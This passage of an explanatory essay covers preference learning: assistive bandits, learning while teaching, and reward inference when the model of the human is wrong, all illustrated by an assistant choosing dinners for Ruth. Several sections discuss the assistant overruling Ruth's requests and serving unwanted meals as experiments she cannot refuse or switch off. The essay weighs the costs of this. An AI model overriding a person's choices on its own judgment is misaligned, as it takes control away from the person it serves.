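so a student can learn as fast through both links as through the worse one alone.

Their teacher works in blocks. She counts the yeses among her observations in one block, and reports the count during the next block by sending a run of yeses followed by a run of noes. If α is the share of yeses she observed, the share she sends is f(α). With both error rates equal to p, f(α) is 0 up to α = p, then D(α‖p) / (2D(½‖p)) up to α = ½, and the upper half mirrors the lower one. (If one link is cleaner than the other, adding artificial noise to it makes them equal.)

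With an error rate of 0.3 and blocks of 100, a teacher who observes 50 yeses sends 50. If she observes 60, she sends 87, and if she observes 70 or more, she sends 100. This is a compromise between forwarding, which would send 60 yeses when she observes 60, and a best guess, which would send 100. The compromise exaggerates the evidence but still lets the student distinguish a narrow majority from a clear one. Sorting the messages also helps the student spot errors, since a lone yes in a long run of noes is probably a mistake.

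The proof compares the counts a teacher might see if the answer is yes with those she might see if it is no. Some counts are misleading and produce messages that are hard to tell apart. Ling and Scarlett chose f so that the more alike two messages are, the less likely the counts behind them. The student weighs all the blocks together without having to decide on any one of them.

Ruth would have trouble using this. The proof guarantees a rate of at least D(½‖p) − 2 ln(k + 1)/k for blocks of length k. At an error rate of 0.3, the bound guarantees nothing for blocks of 100 and 0.073 for blocks of 1,000, which is still slightly worse than waiting. The strategy may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing that learning while teaching need not reduce the rate in the long run. The theorem also assumes that both sides know p and q.

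The ceiling isn't always reachable when errors are more common in one direction. This could happen if bad cooking makes good food seem bad but nothing makes bad food seem good. A sequel, *Optimal 1-bit Error Exponent for 2-hop Relaying with Binary-Input Channels* (Ling and Scarlett, 2023), gives the exact best rate for all such cases with a one-bit truth and one-bit messages.

### When the answer is a number

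Jog and Loh also studied a teacher who is estimating a number, and here plain forwarding is the best strategy. Suppose Ruth is trying to work out how hot she likes her food on a scale of 0 to 100. Each meal gives her an impression with a standard deviation of σ₁ around the truth, and the assistant's reading of her message adds an independent error with a standard deviation of σ₂. If she forwards every impression and the assistant averages them, the variance of its estimate after n meals is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n. If she waits and then teaches for a fraction ε of the time, and the assistant averages what she sends, the variance is

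σ₁²/((1 − ε)n) + σ₂²/(εn),

which is always larger.

If both standard deviations are 10 points and there are 100 meals, forwarding leaves a typical error of 1.4 points, while waiting through half the meals leaves an error of 2. The error would still be 1.4 if Ruth knew her final average from the start and sent it every time. She gains nothing by averaging first because the assistant's averaging already removes as much of both kinds of noise as possible.

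This result holds only if each message is right on average. Otherwise Ruth could multiply every score by 1,000 and have the assistant divide by 1,000, which would make its misreadings negligible.

*Statistical Mean Estimation with Coded Relayed Observations* (Ling, Yang and Scarlett, 2025) considers a teacher who estimates a number and sends it through a noisy channel, one symbol at a time. Suppose Ruth wants to convey what share of Ethiopian dishes she likes, to within 10 percentage points, and the assistant mishears 10% of her yeses and noes. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a larger error shrinks at a rate of 0.013 if she forwards each reaction, and at most 0.019 if she forms one estimate and then sends it. If she instead sends a count for each block of reactions, using an error-correcting code, the rate is 0.020, the same as if the assistant had seen her reactions directly. Whether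 forwarding is the best way to send a number therefore depends on what a message can carry.

### Reporting evidence and doubt

Ruth can give the assistant more than one bit a week. She can say that she has liked seven meals out of ten, which tells it both her current verdict and roughly how sure she is. If she only said "yes", it couldn't tell whether she had liked 52 meals out of 100 or 90. The assistant needs to know the difference if it has other evidence to weigh against hers, or has to decide whether to serve Ethiopian food at a party.

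Evidence matters even more when several teachers can hear one another's verdicts. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) analyses groups of perfectly rational people who keep receiving private evidence and see one another's choices but not one another's evidence. If the evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their evidence. An early wrong consensus can last a long time, even after everyone's private evidence has turned against it, because each person reads the others' choices as support for it. If Ruth's family hear one another's opinions at the table before giving the assistant their own, the assistant should not count them as independent witnesses.

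Verdicts can still be useful alongside evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight people guessed over 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The majority was six to four, and each person saw one ball per round. People who saw everyone's balls and past guesses were right more often than those who saw only everyone's balls, although the guesses added no information. They relied on other people's guesses almost entirely when the two colours were nearly tied, perhaps because somebody else had added up the evidence better. A person learning from Ruth might need this help, though an assistant that counts accurately would not.

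Her behaviour may also reveal doubt that she doesn't report. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer can learn how good different options are by watching an algorithm explore them, even when the choices it settles on would leave this ambiguous. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead infer such an algorithm's current estimate of how much better one option is than another. Their method becomes unreliable once the algorithm nearly always picks the same option.

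The exact rates are less likely to carry over to people's objectives, because they depend on errors being independent. Suppose there is only one Ethiopian restaurant in town, with a 10% chance that its cook is poor enough to ruin every meal. Ruth's chance of being wrong stays at 10% or more however often she goes, so her learning rate is zero and no teaching strategy can raise the assistant's above zero. The assistant will become confident in her verdict if that is all she reports, but if she also says where she ate, it can suggest trying another restaurant.

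The model also assumes that the truth is fixed and that the teacher receives new evidence at every step, whatever she believes. But there may be no fixed truth about some of Ruth's preferences, and she learns about Ethiopian food only in the weeks when she orders it. After two bad meals, she may never order it again.

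## Can a machine help a person who is learning what they like?

If Ruth gives up on Ethiopian food after two bad meals, the assistant could serve it to her again. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) shows when a machine can help someone in this way without directly observing whether they enjoyed the meal.

### Ruth asks and the assistant serves

The model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying them out and using the one that looks best. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

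1. Ruth asks for a dish, based on what she has eaten so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant serves that dish or a different one, based on her requests and what it has served before.
3. Ruth eats the dinner and finds out whether she enjoys it.

The diner's tastes stay fixed, but she may enjoy the same dish more on some nights than on others. Suppose she enjoys Ethiopian food 80% of the time and stew 50% of the time. Each stew dinner then adds 0.3 to her regret, which is the total enjoyment she loses compared with always eating her best dish.

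If Ruth already knew her tastes and only asked for the wrong dish by a random slip, the assistant could serve whatever she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret would then never exceed

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

however many dinners she ate. Here μ* is the average reward of her best dish and f* is the share of her requests that name it, while μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for each of the other dishes. If stew is worth 2 and pizza 1, and she asks for stew 73% of the time, the limit is 8.9, or about nine mistaken pizzas in a lifetime. The total is finite because the chance that pizza is ahead in the count shrinks exponentially as her requests accumulate.

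There is no such limit if Ruth is still learning. Even a person who feels every reward has to keep retrying dishes that seem worse, in case she was unlucky with them. The chance that bad luck has misled her falls exponentially with the number of tries, so the number of tries she needs grows with the logarithm of the number of dinners. It doubles between 100 dinners and 10,000. The assistant can't know more about the rewards than Ruth has experienced, so together they can't avoid this logarithmic growth in regret either.

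### An early favourite that sticks

Serving the most requested dish works for an expert who sometimes asks for the wrong one, but it can fail permanently for a learner. Suppose Ruth knows she enjoys stew half the time, and asks for Ethiopian food first because she is curious. After that, she always asks for the dish with the better average so far. Her first Ethiopian dinner has a 20% chance of being bad, and if it is, she asks for stew the next night.

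Each dish now has one request. If the assistant breaks ties by her latest request, it serves stew. She learns nothing new about Ethiopian food from that, so she asks for stew again, and stew moves ahead in the assistant's count. From then on, she keeps asking for stew and the assistant keeps serving it. The pair loses at least 0.06 good dinners a night on average (20% of 0.3), and the loss never shrinks. After three years, the assistant has counted about a thousand requests for stew as separate pieces of evidence, although they all stem from one bad meal.

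Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, show that this is a general problem. They study customers who each choose between two products after reading all the earlier reviews, and who never experiment for the benefit of later customers. Such a crowd behaves like one learner who always picks what looks best. The chance that nearly everyone ends up with the worse product doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. Pessimism about uncertain products doesn't help, but a small share of optimists, who give those products the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduces the loss. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as typical when someone who never experiments picks from a fixed set of options. They can do little harm, though. If Ruth would like dozens of dishes almost equally, she misses very little by settling on an early favourite.

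The assistant can also prevent the problem by experimenting on a schedule. It might serve Ethiopian food on nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which takes up 10 of the first 100 nights but only 100 of the first 10,000. On other nights it serves whatever Ruth has requested most often. She keeps getting new evidence, so her average for Ethiopian food approaches 80% and she starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per dinner then falls to zero, provided that she asks most often, though not necessarily every night, for the dish with the best average so far.

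This guarantee holds only in the very long run. If Ruth asked for stew on the first 100 nights before learning that she preferred Ethiopian food, Ethiopian food would need about 100 more requests to overtake stew. The assistant has the same problem as the student who counts all of a teacher's early guesses.

### Bad at choosing, easy to help

Now suppose Ruth follows a much cruder rule, win-stay-lose-shift. If she enjoyed last night's dinner, she asks for the same again, and if she didn't, she asks for something else. She forgets everything before last night. Left to herself, she would eat Ethiopian food on 71% of nights and stew on 29%, forever, because she goes back to stew after every bad Ethiopian dinner.

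With an assistant that knows her rule, she can do as well as the best possible bandit player. Each request tells it whether she enjoyed the dinner before:

| Night | Ruth asks for | So last night's dinner was | Good dinners the assistant has counted | It serves | Ruth's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stew | – | None yet | Stew | Bad |
| 2 | Ethiopian | Bad | Stew 0 of 1 | Ethiopian | Good |
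| 3 | Ethiopian | Good | Stew 0 of 1, Ethiopian 1 of 1 | Ethiopian | Bad |
| 4 | Stew | Bad | Stew 0 of 1, Ethiopian 1 of 2 | Ethiopian | Good |
| 5 | Ethiopian | Good | Stew 0 of 1, Ethiopian 2 of 3 | Ethiopian | Good |

On night 4 she asks for stew, and the assistant overrules her because it remembers more than she does. It has all the information that a player who felt the rewards would have, so it can run any bandit strategy, including those whose regret grows only logarithmically.

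The trick works only if Ruth follows the rule exactly. If she asks for something else because she had stew yesterday and wants a change, the assistant will record the stew as a bad dinner. Chan and colleagues also describe a more extreme version, where the person asks for option 1 after any good result and option 0 after any bad one, whatever they would like next. These requests are really ratings, so it would be simpler to let Ruth say whether she enjoyed her dinner, but the model doesn't allow this.

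A more general result concerns how much her requests must reveal. Suppose each of N dishes is equally likely to be her favourite, and the assistant is to serve the wrong one with a probability of at most f on a given night. Her requests up to then must have carried at least

(1 − f)·log₂N − 1

bits of information about which dish is best, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. For 100 dishes and a 5% chance of error, that is 5.3 bits. A dinner that is simply good or bad provides at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least six dinners, and realistically far more. The bound is a weak one, and for two dishes it is never above zero. But it does imply that Ruth has to find things out as well as reveal them, because her requests can't carry information about dishes she has never tried.

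### Training on one learner and helping another

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people. Each game had four options and 50 rounds, and every option paid 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise nothing. They trained a neural network to assist each of several types of person, then tried every network with every type. The learners were:

- a mostly greedy one, who picks the option with the best average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random
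- one who uses win-stay-lose-shift
- one who uses Thompson sampling, picking each option as often as it is likely to be the best
- one who uses an upper credible limit, which favours uncertain options and which researchers have used to model human choices
- one who uses the Gittins index, which is optimal in an endless game where later rewards count for less.

There was also a noisy expert, who knows the best option from the start but sometimes picks at random. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance, for some of the combinations:

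| Actual learner | Assistant trained on the same learner | Trained on the mostly greedy learner | Trained on the Gittins learner | Trained on the noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
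| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the learner was a noisy expert made things worse for four of the five learners. The assistant trained on the mostly greedy learner helped every learner except the Gittins one, which had little room for improvement. That assistant would be a reasonable first choice for a designer who doesn't know how Ruth learns. The mostly greedy learner itself, however, did worse with every assistant trained on a different learner.

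With the right assistant, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins learner had without help. Across twelve learners, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best option tended to have less regret (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who chose more randomly were harder to help.

Mistaking a learner for an expert also distorted an observer's inferences. Chan and colleagues calculated what an observer should believe about the payouts after watching five choices. For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed the learner was a noisy expert ended up further from the truth than one who had seen no choices.

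In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act itself or let the person act. It learned to try the options first so that the person could experience them, then watch what the person chose, and finally stick with the apparent favourite. Nobody had programmed this sequence. With a noisy expert, the assistant skipped the first stage because the expert already knew what they liked.

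These simulations don't show how to train an assistant for a real person, which is the hardest practical problem. Chan and colleagues could train each assistant on millions of rounds because they knew how the simulated person learned and what reward each round brought. Nobody knows this about Ruth. The trained networks weren't the best possible assistants either. The one built for the Gittins learner left that learner 0.71 worse off, a loss it could have avoided by granting every request. The model is also very simple. In it, last night's dinner doesn't affect how much Ruth enjoys tonight's, and liking one Ethiopian dish doesn't make her more or less likely to enjoy another.

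An assistant may fail to help a person even when it has an exact description of their bias. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who is too wary of losses and gave the assistant the formula for this bias. The assistant could also observe what kind of outcome each choice had, but not what that outcome was worth to the person. When the risky option was better, assistance raised the average total from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not statistically significant, while an unbiased player scored 100.4. When the safe option was better, assistance lowered the total from 161.4 to 159.2, because the person's caution had been helping them.

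### Trials with people

Researchers have run few tests with real people, and those tests differ from the model in important ways. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 rounds at a time. An algorithm suggested a machine in each round, but the player made the final choice. Unlike Ruth's assistant, the algorithm could see the payouts.

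People playing alone had an average regret of 23, and the best algorithm alone had 22. Together they did better than either did alone. But an algorithm's regret when playing alone did not reliably predict how much it would help a person. Another algorithm, which had a regret of 23 alone, helped people no more than a crude one that had 36. This is consistent with the win-stay-lose-shift result, except that here the machine's solo performance was misleading.

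Players switched to the suggested machine immediately only about once in 30 rounds, but the advice influenced their later choices. With help, they took fewer than two rounds on average to choose what the best algorithm would have suggested, compared with 5.4 without it. If Ruth turns down Ethiopian food tonight, the suggestion may still affect what she asks for next week.

The players also seemed to do best with an algorithm that explored as they did. Of the 21 who tried everything early and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the algorithm that did the same, compared with only 16% of the 31 who kept spreading their choices around. However, the researchers sorted people into these groups by hand, and the second group's average regret was about the same with that algorithm as with the crude one.

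Researchers can also measure how people learn instead of assuming a rule. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, recorded 12 people getting used to a robot arm that drifted to one side, and fitted a neural network to how their control of it changed. Using this model, the robot exaggerated its drift at first so that people would notice it. Ten new participants steered significantly better with this teaching than without it, though they didn't feel that they had improved. These participants were learning about the robot's drift, which the researchers could measure. The researchers only simulated cases in which the person's preferences changed, and there they assumed that the robot knew best.

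The people who played slot machines in Pandya and colleagues' study and in *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021) didn't have to learn what they liked either. They knew that more coins were better and only had to learn which machine paid the most.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying tastes, with people who used language models to write stories, poems and essays. Someone may ask for "a unique tone" and be unable to say which one until they have seen a draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The researchers trained small language models on simulated users whose wishes branched from general to specific, such as from an animal to a pet to a tabby cat. A simulated user can't ask for a cat until the model has mentioned or shown one, or has come close with enough other suggestions. One model did worse when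 the researchers told it to help users discover what they wanted, because it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't yet answer instead of offering concrete options, which worked better.

In a trial with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10. The figure was 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions to help people explore. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models was one person. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, but others found its options "overwhelming". The training also assumes that users already have each wish and need the right example to recognize it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead form their wishes from what the model shows them, which would give it more influence.

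People also explore without prompting. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler (2025) observed 25 people designing signals for a small robot. They looked into only the behaviours that interested them, and Dennler used this browsing as evidence about which features mattered to them. An assistant could learn something from the recipes Ruth opens, even if she never cooks them.

### Who pays for the experiments?

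In the assistive bandit, the assistant experiments by choosing dinners that Ruth has to eat. Suppose she enjoys stew 50% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that she would enjoy Ethiopian food 80% of the time and a 90% chance that she would enjoy it only 20% of the time. If it took five Ethiopian dinners to find out which is true, she would enjoy 1.2 fewer dinners on average during the experiment, and gain an average of 0.03 enjoyable dinners for each dinner afterwards. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if she will eat at least 40 more dinners with the assistant after it ends. Even then, there is a 90% chance that she will eat five dinners she is less likely to enjoy than stew and gain nothing afterwards.

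Learning takes longer when the assistant sees only which recommendations the user accepts. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study this case because few users bother to give ratings. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* models a user who turns down a recommendation only when her own experience indicates that something else is clearly better. Her early refusals may rest on bad luck, so the system first has to give her enough experience to make her refusals trustworthy. With ten options and a typical user, the paper's formula requires 200 accepted recommendations for a 10% chance of error at this stage, and 20,000 for a 0.1% chance. A system that saw the rewards would need only about three times as many recommendations for a 0.1% chance of error as for a 10% chance. Yao and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable. If δ is the chance of error, the number of recommendations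 grows in proportion to 1/δ when the system sees only acceptances, and to log(1/δ) when it sees the rewards.

The system's performance also depends on how fast the user learns. In a follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system offers two items at a time and the user judges them by her experience of similar ones. Over T rounds, the method's regret grows roughly as T^(½ + γ), where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches ½ for one whose estimates never settle. When γ is close to 0, running 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round about a hundredfold. At γ = ¼ it cuts it only tenfold, and at ½ the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. The paper also describes a vicious circle in which skewed early recommendations teach the user mainly about the recommended items, and she may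 then reject the best item every time it appears.

Ruth could spare the assistant some of this by experimenting more herself, but that would also give her worse dinners. Petriconi and colleagues restate a limit that Guo and colleagues proved on how accurately an observer can estimate an option's value by watching someone else choose. If that person tries the option n times on average, the observer's typical error is at least 1/(16√n). An efficient learner tries an inferior dish only about log T times in T dinners, so this minimum error falls by just 29% between 100 dinners and 10,000. This doesn't matter while Ruth's favourite, the Ethiopian restaurant, is open. If it closes, the assistant will know little about her second choice because she settled on her first so quickly.

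In all these calculations, a bad dinner is a small loss that later dinners can make up for, and Ruth puts up with being overruled. In Chan and colleagues' model, she can't refuse the food, cook for herself or switch the assistant off. A real person might do any of these after the third unwanted Ethiopian dinner, before the experiments had led to better ones. An assistant that only made suggestions would be less likely to provoke her, but she might never try the dish again.

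Some experiments are also too dangerous to schedule. A guarantee about long-run average regret allows any finite number of disasters, such as serious allergic reactions, whose harm can't be measured as a fraction of one dinner's value. Other choices come up only once. Ruth will plan one funeral for her father, so there are no later rounds in which to use what an experiment reveals.

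## What does a learner infer when its model of the teacher is wrong?

An assistant that wrongly assumes Ruth already knows her tastes can leave her worse off than having no assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they go wrong in pursuing it, so the assistant cannot avoid this problem just by watching Ruth for longer.

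### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns R into behaviour, including the person's skills, habits and biases. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

The learner sees the teacher's behaviour π and has to work out both her planner p and her reward function R. Suppose Ruth orders pizza every Friday. She may love pizza and choose well. She may prefer stew but give in to the pizzeria's adverts, or she may want nothing in particular and order out of habit. She may even detest pizza and reliably pick the dinner she will like least. All of these explanations predict the same order. Every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the behaviour the learner has seen.

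More observation would not help, because the learner in the proof already knows exactly what Ruth would do in every situation. That includes what she would say if asked about pizza, so her own account is just more behaviour to explain.

Scientists with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces p and R, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

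- Ruth wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- Ruth gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the most rewarding action.
- Ruth gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the least rewarding action.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and these explanations contain little else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation needs more. For example, it has to include how much an advert sways Ruth and whether it sways her more about pizza than about soup. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. If Ruth wants R and errs in certain ways, her behaviour also fits somebody who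 wants −R and errs in the opposite ways. Simplicity can't rule out that explanation either, because its program is only slightly longer.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational for either. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which reward she has, but only if we assume that she isn't making mistakes in those hands.

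Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake. People make them about one another all the time and often agree, so the theorem doesn't show that inferring goals is hopeless. A designer could assume that Ruth usually does better than chance, which rules out the mirror image. That doesn't settle the case of the pizza advert, where the designer also has to decide whether adverts inform or mislead her. A learner that assumes nothing can't limit the damage by being cautious, because whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

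### How much harm can a small error do?

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make mistakes at random, which is not entirely true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of people, so they ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small error in the model of the person need not lead to only a small error in the inferred reward, but that it probably does in ordinary cases. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and large when the person often does things to which the model gives very low probability.

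Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any error ε, however small. There is always a possible person whose behaviour is within ε of the model in every situation, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared distance between that person's true reward parameters and those the learner infers is more than half the largest possible.

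For example, suppose Ruth sets the heat of her curry on a continuous dial from 0 to 1 and stops near 0.9. The assistant infers that she likes hot food. But suppose people who like the mildest food have a quirk that the model omits. One time in a thousand, they stop within a particular sliver of the dial, a trillionth of its length, and Ruth stopped inside it. Other people stop there about one time in a trillion. Her choice is then overwhelming evidence that she likes mild food, although the model is wrong about only one choice in a thousand. The proof places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

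Their positive result rules out such quirks. If θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's behaviour and π̃ the model, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)].

The left-hand side averages the squared error over possible sets of demonstrations, and the right-hand side averages the divergence over the situations the person meets. The result requires both the person and the model to be strongly log-concave. This means that a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter bends downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. The curve then has at most one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. The quirk about the dial breaks this rule, because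 stopping at that exact point is likely for people who like the mildest food, unlikely for those who like it slightly hotter, and more likely again for those who like it hot. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the rule without a contrived quirk.

For Ruth's choice between stew and pizza, with β = 1 and a difference in reward of at most 3, c is about 0.045. Suppose stew's true lead is 1, so the model predicts that she will choose it 73% of the time, but she actually chooses it 79% of the time. The divergence is about 0.009, and the bound allows the inferred lead to be off by up to 0.64. The assistant infers a lead of 1.32, so the actual error is 0.32, half of what the bound allows. Reducing the divergence to a quarter would halve the error the bound allows, but the actual error could still rise at some point along the way, as in Milli and Dragan's example,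 where correcting one mistake in a model made the inference worse.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of the teacher affect the inferred reward, using small grid maps and a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, cared too little about the future, or misjudged the power of the engines. They also simulated pilots who were still learning to land. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model, and small modelling errors did not cause large mistakes.

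They then recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group. As they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect piloting towards this imitation, the learner inferred the landing pad's position steadily more accurately. This is encouraging, but a designer who doesn't know how people really behave can't move a model directly towards that behaviour. The landing pad also had a definite position throughout, so even the pilots who were still learning had a fixed objective.

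### Errors that more data cannot correct

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the learner unlimited data and applies a stricter test, in which the inferred reward function must rank every possible policy in the same order as the true one. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model passes if its only error is the value of β, but fails with any other error. If Ruth's β is 3 and the assistant assumes 1, it will infer differences in reward that are three times too large, but it will still rank her dinners correctly.

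If the inferred reward function only has to agree with the true one about which policies are best, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. Ruth's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as she takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. The older assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error, even on this easier test.

Neither test allows for a mistake about discounting, which is how much less a person values a reward because it comes later. Suppose Ruth can have pasta tonight, which is worth 1 to her, or start a slow-cooked stew that will be ready in two days and is worth 3. She halves the value of a dinner for each day of waiting, so the stew is worth only 0.75 to her tonight. With β = 1, she chooses pasta 56% of the time. If the assistant assumes that she discounts by only 10% a day, it will conclude that the stew is worth 0.93. It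 will therefore serve her pasta even when both are ready to eat, and it will still reach that conclusion after watching ten more years of dinners. Skalse and Abate show that nearly any natural model is vulnerable in this way to mistakes about discounting and about how actions affect the world.

They point out that their tests require an exact match, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. Hong and colleagues have a bound for this case, but it is very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 3.6, which is about 400 times the divergence in the stew and pizza example.

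The learner may also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

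In simulations on grid maps, most mistakes about which options the person had didn't change what the robot did, but some made it learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose Ruth gets home late, finds only tinned ravioli and mouldy bread, and eats the ravioli. If the assistant doesn't know about the bread and thinks she could have had any of five fresh dinners, the ravioli is the worst option on its list. It will infer that she likes whatever makes ravioli worse than the others. Only one of the five kinds of mistake that Freedman and colleagues tested allows this, and its average regret was 2.1, compared with 0.2 or less for the others. That average depends heavily on a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

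Freedman and colleagues also prove that these mistakes cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list, and if each list is equally likely to be the one the person chose from while the robot assumes the other. They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that the person had many options. This helps if the person considered the best option, but it causes the mistake with the peanuts. It would also cause a mistake with Ethiopian food, which is on the assistant's list of options but not yet on Ruth's.

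### What mistakes can reveal

A bias that the learner understands can help it infer preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences about things like speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences were, so an observer learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if the preference for speed was strong enough. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned started by giving each set of preferences a 25% chance. After watching, the observer typically gave the true set about 50% for the short-sighted driver, and still 25% for the far-sighted one.

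Random slips can also be informative. If Ruth always chose the better of two dinners, the assistant would learn only which one she preferred. Because she chooses stew 73% of the time, the assistant can also infer how much she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many reward functions they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it exactly.

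This advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. As in the assistive bandit, a learner that wrongly assumed the person's mistakes were random could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which guarantees little unless the model is already close to the person's real behaviour.

Often the observer did much better by knowing the kind of bias, even with the wrong figure for its strength. Suppose the assistant knew that Ruth was impatient but thought that she took off 40% a day instead of 50%. It would value the stew at 2.1, which is still too low but well above the pasta. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that the assistant couldn't learn from her dinners alone that she was impatient. Chan and colleagues used simulations for much the same reason. To infer real people's true preferences, they would have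 had to make assumptions about the biases they wanted to study.

Uncertainty about the world can also make people's choices reveal more about their values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a negative test were certain to be right, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision would reveal nothing about anyone's values. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how much the decision-maker values public health compared with freedom of movement.

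Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to throw away leftovers. Let c be the cost of throwing away good food, and 1 − c the cost of keeping food that has gone off. The best rule is to throw the food away when the probability that it has gone off is at least c. If Ruth's threshold is 10%, she considers keeping bad food nine times as bad as wasting good food. If she only ever had food that was plainly fresh or plainly rotten, no algorithm could find her threshold. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of decisions that Laidlaw and Russell's theorem requires is

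ln(2/δ) / (p·ε),

where p measures how often cases close to the threshold come up. If Ruth's leftovers are spread evenly between certainly fresh and certainly off, p is 1, and the assistant needs about 185 decisions to find her threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it needs about 1,850.

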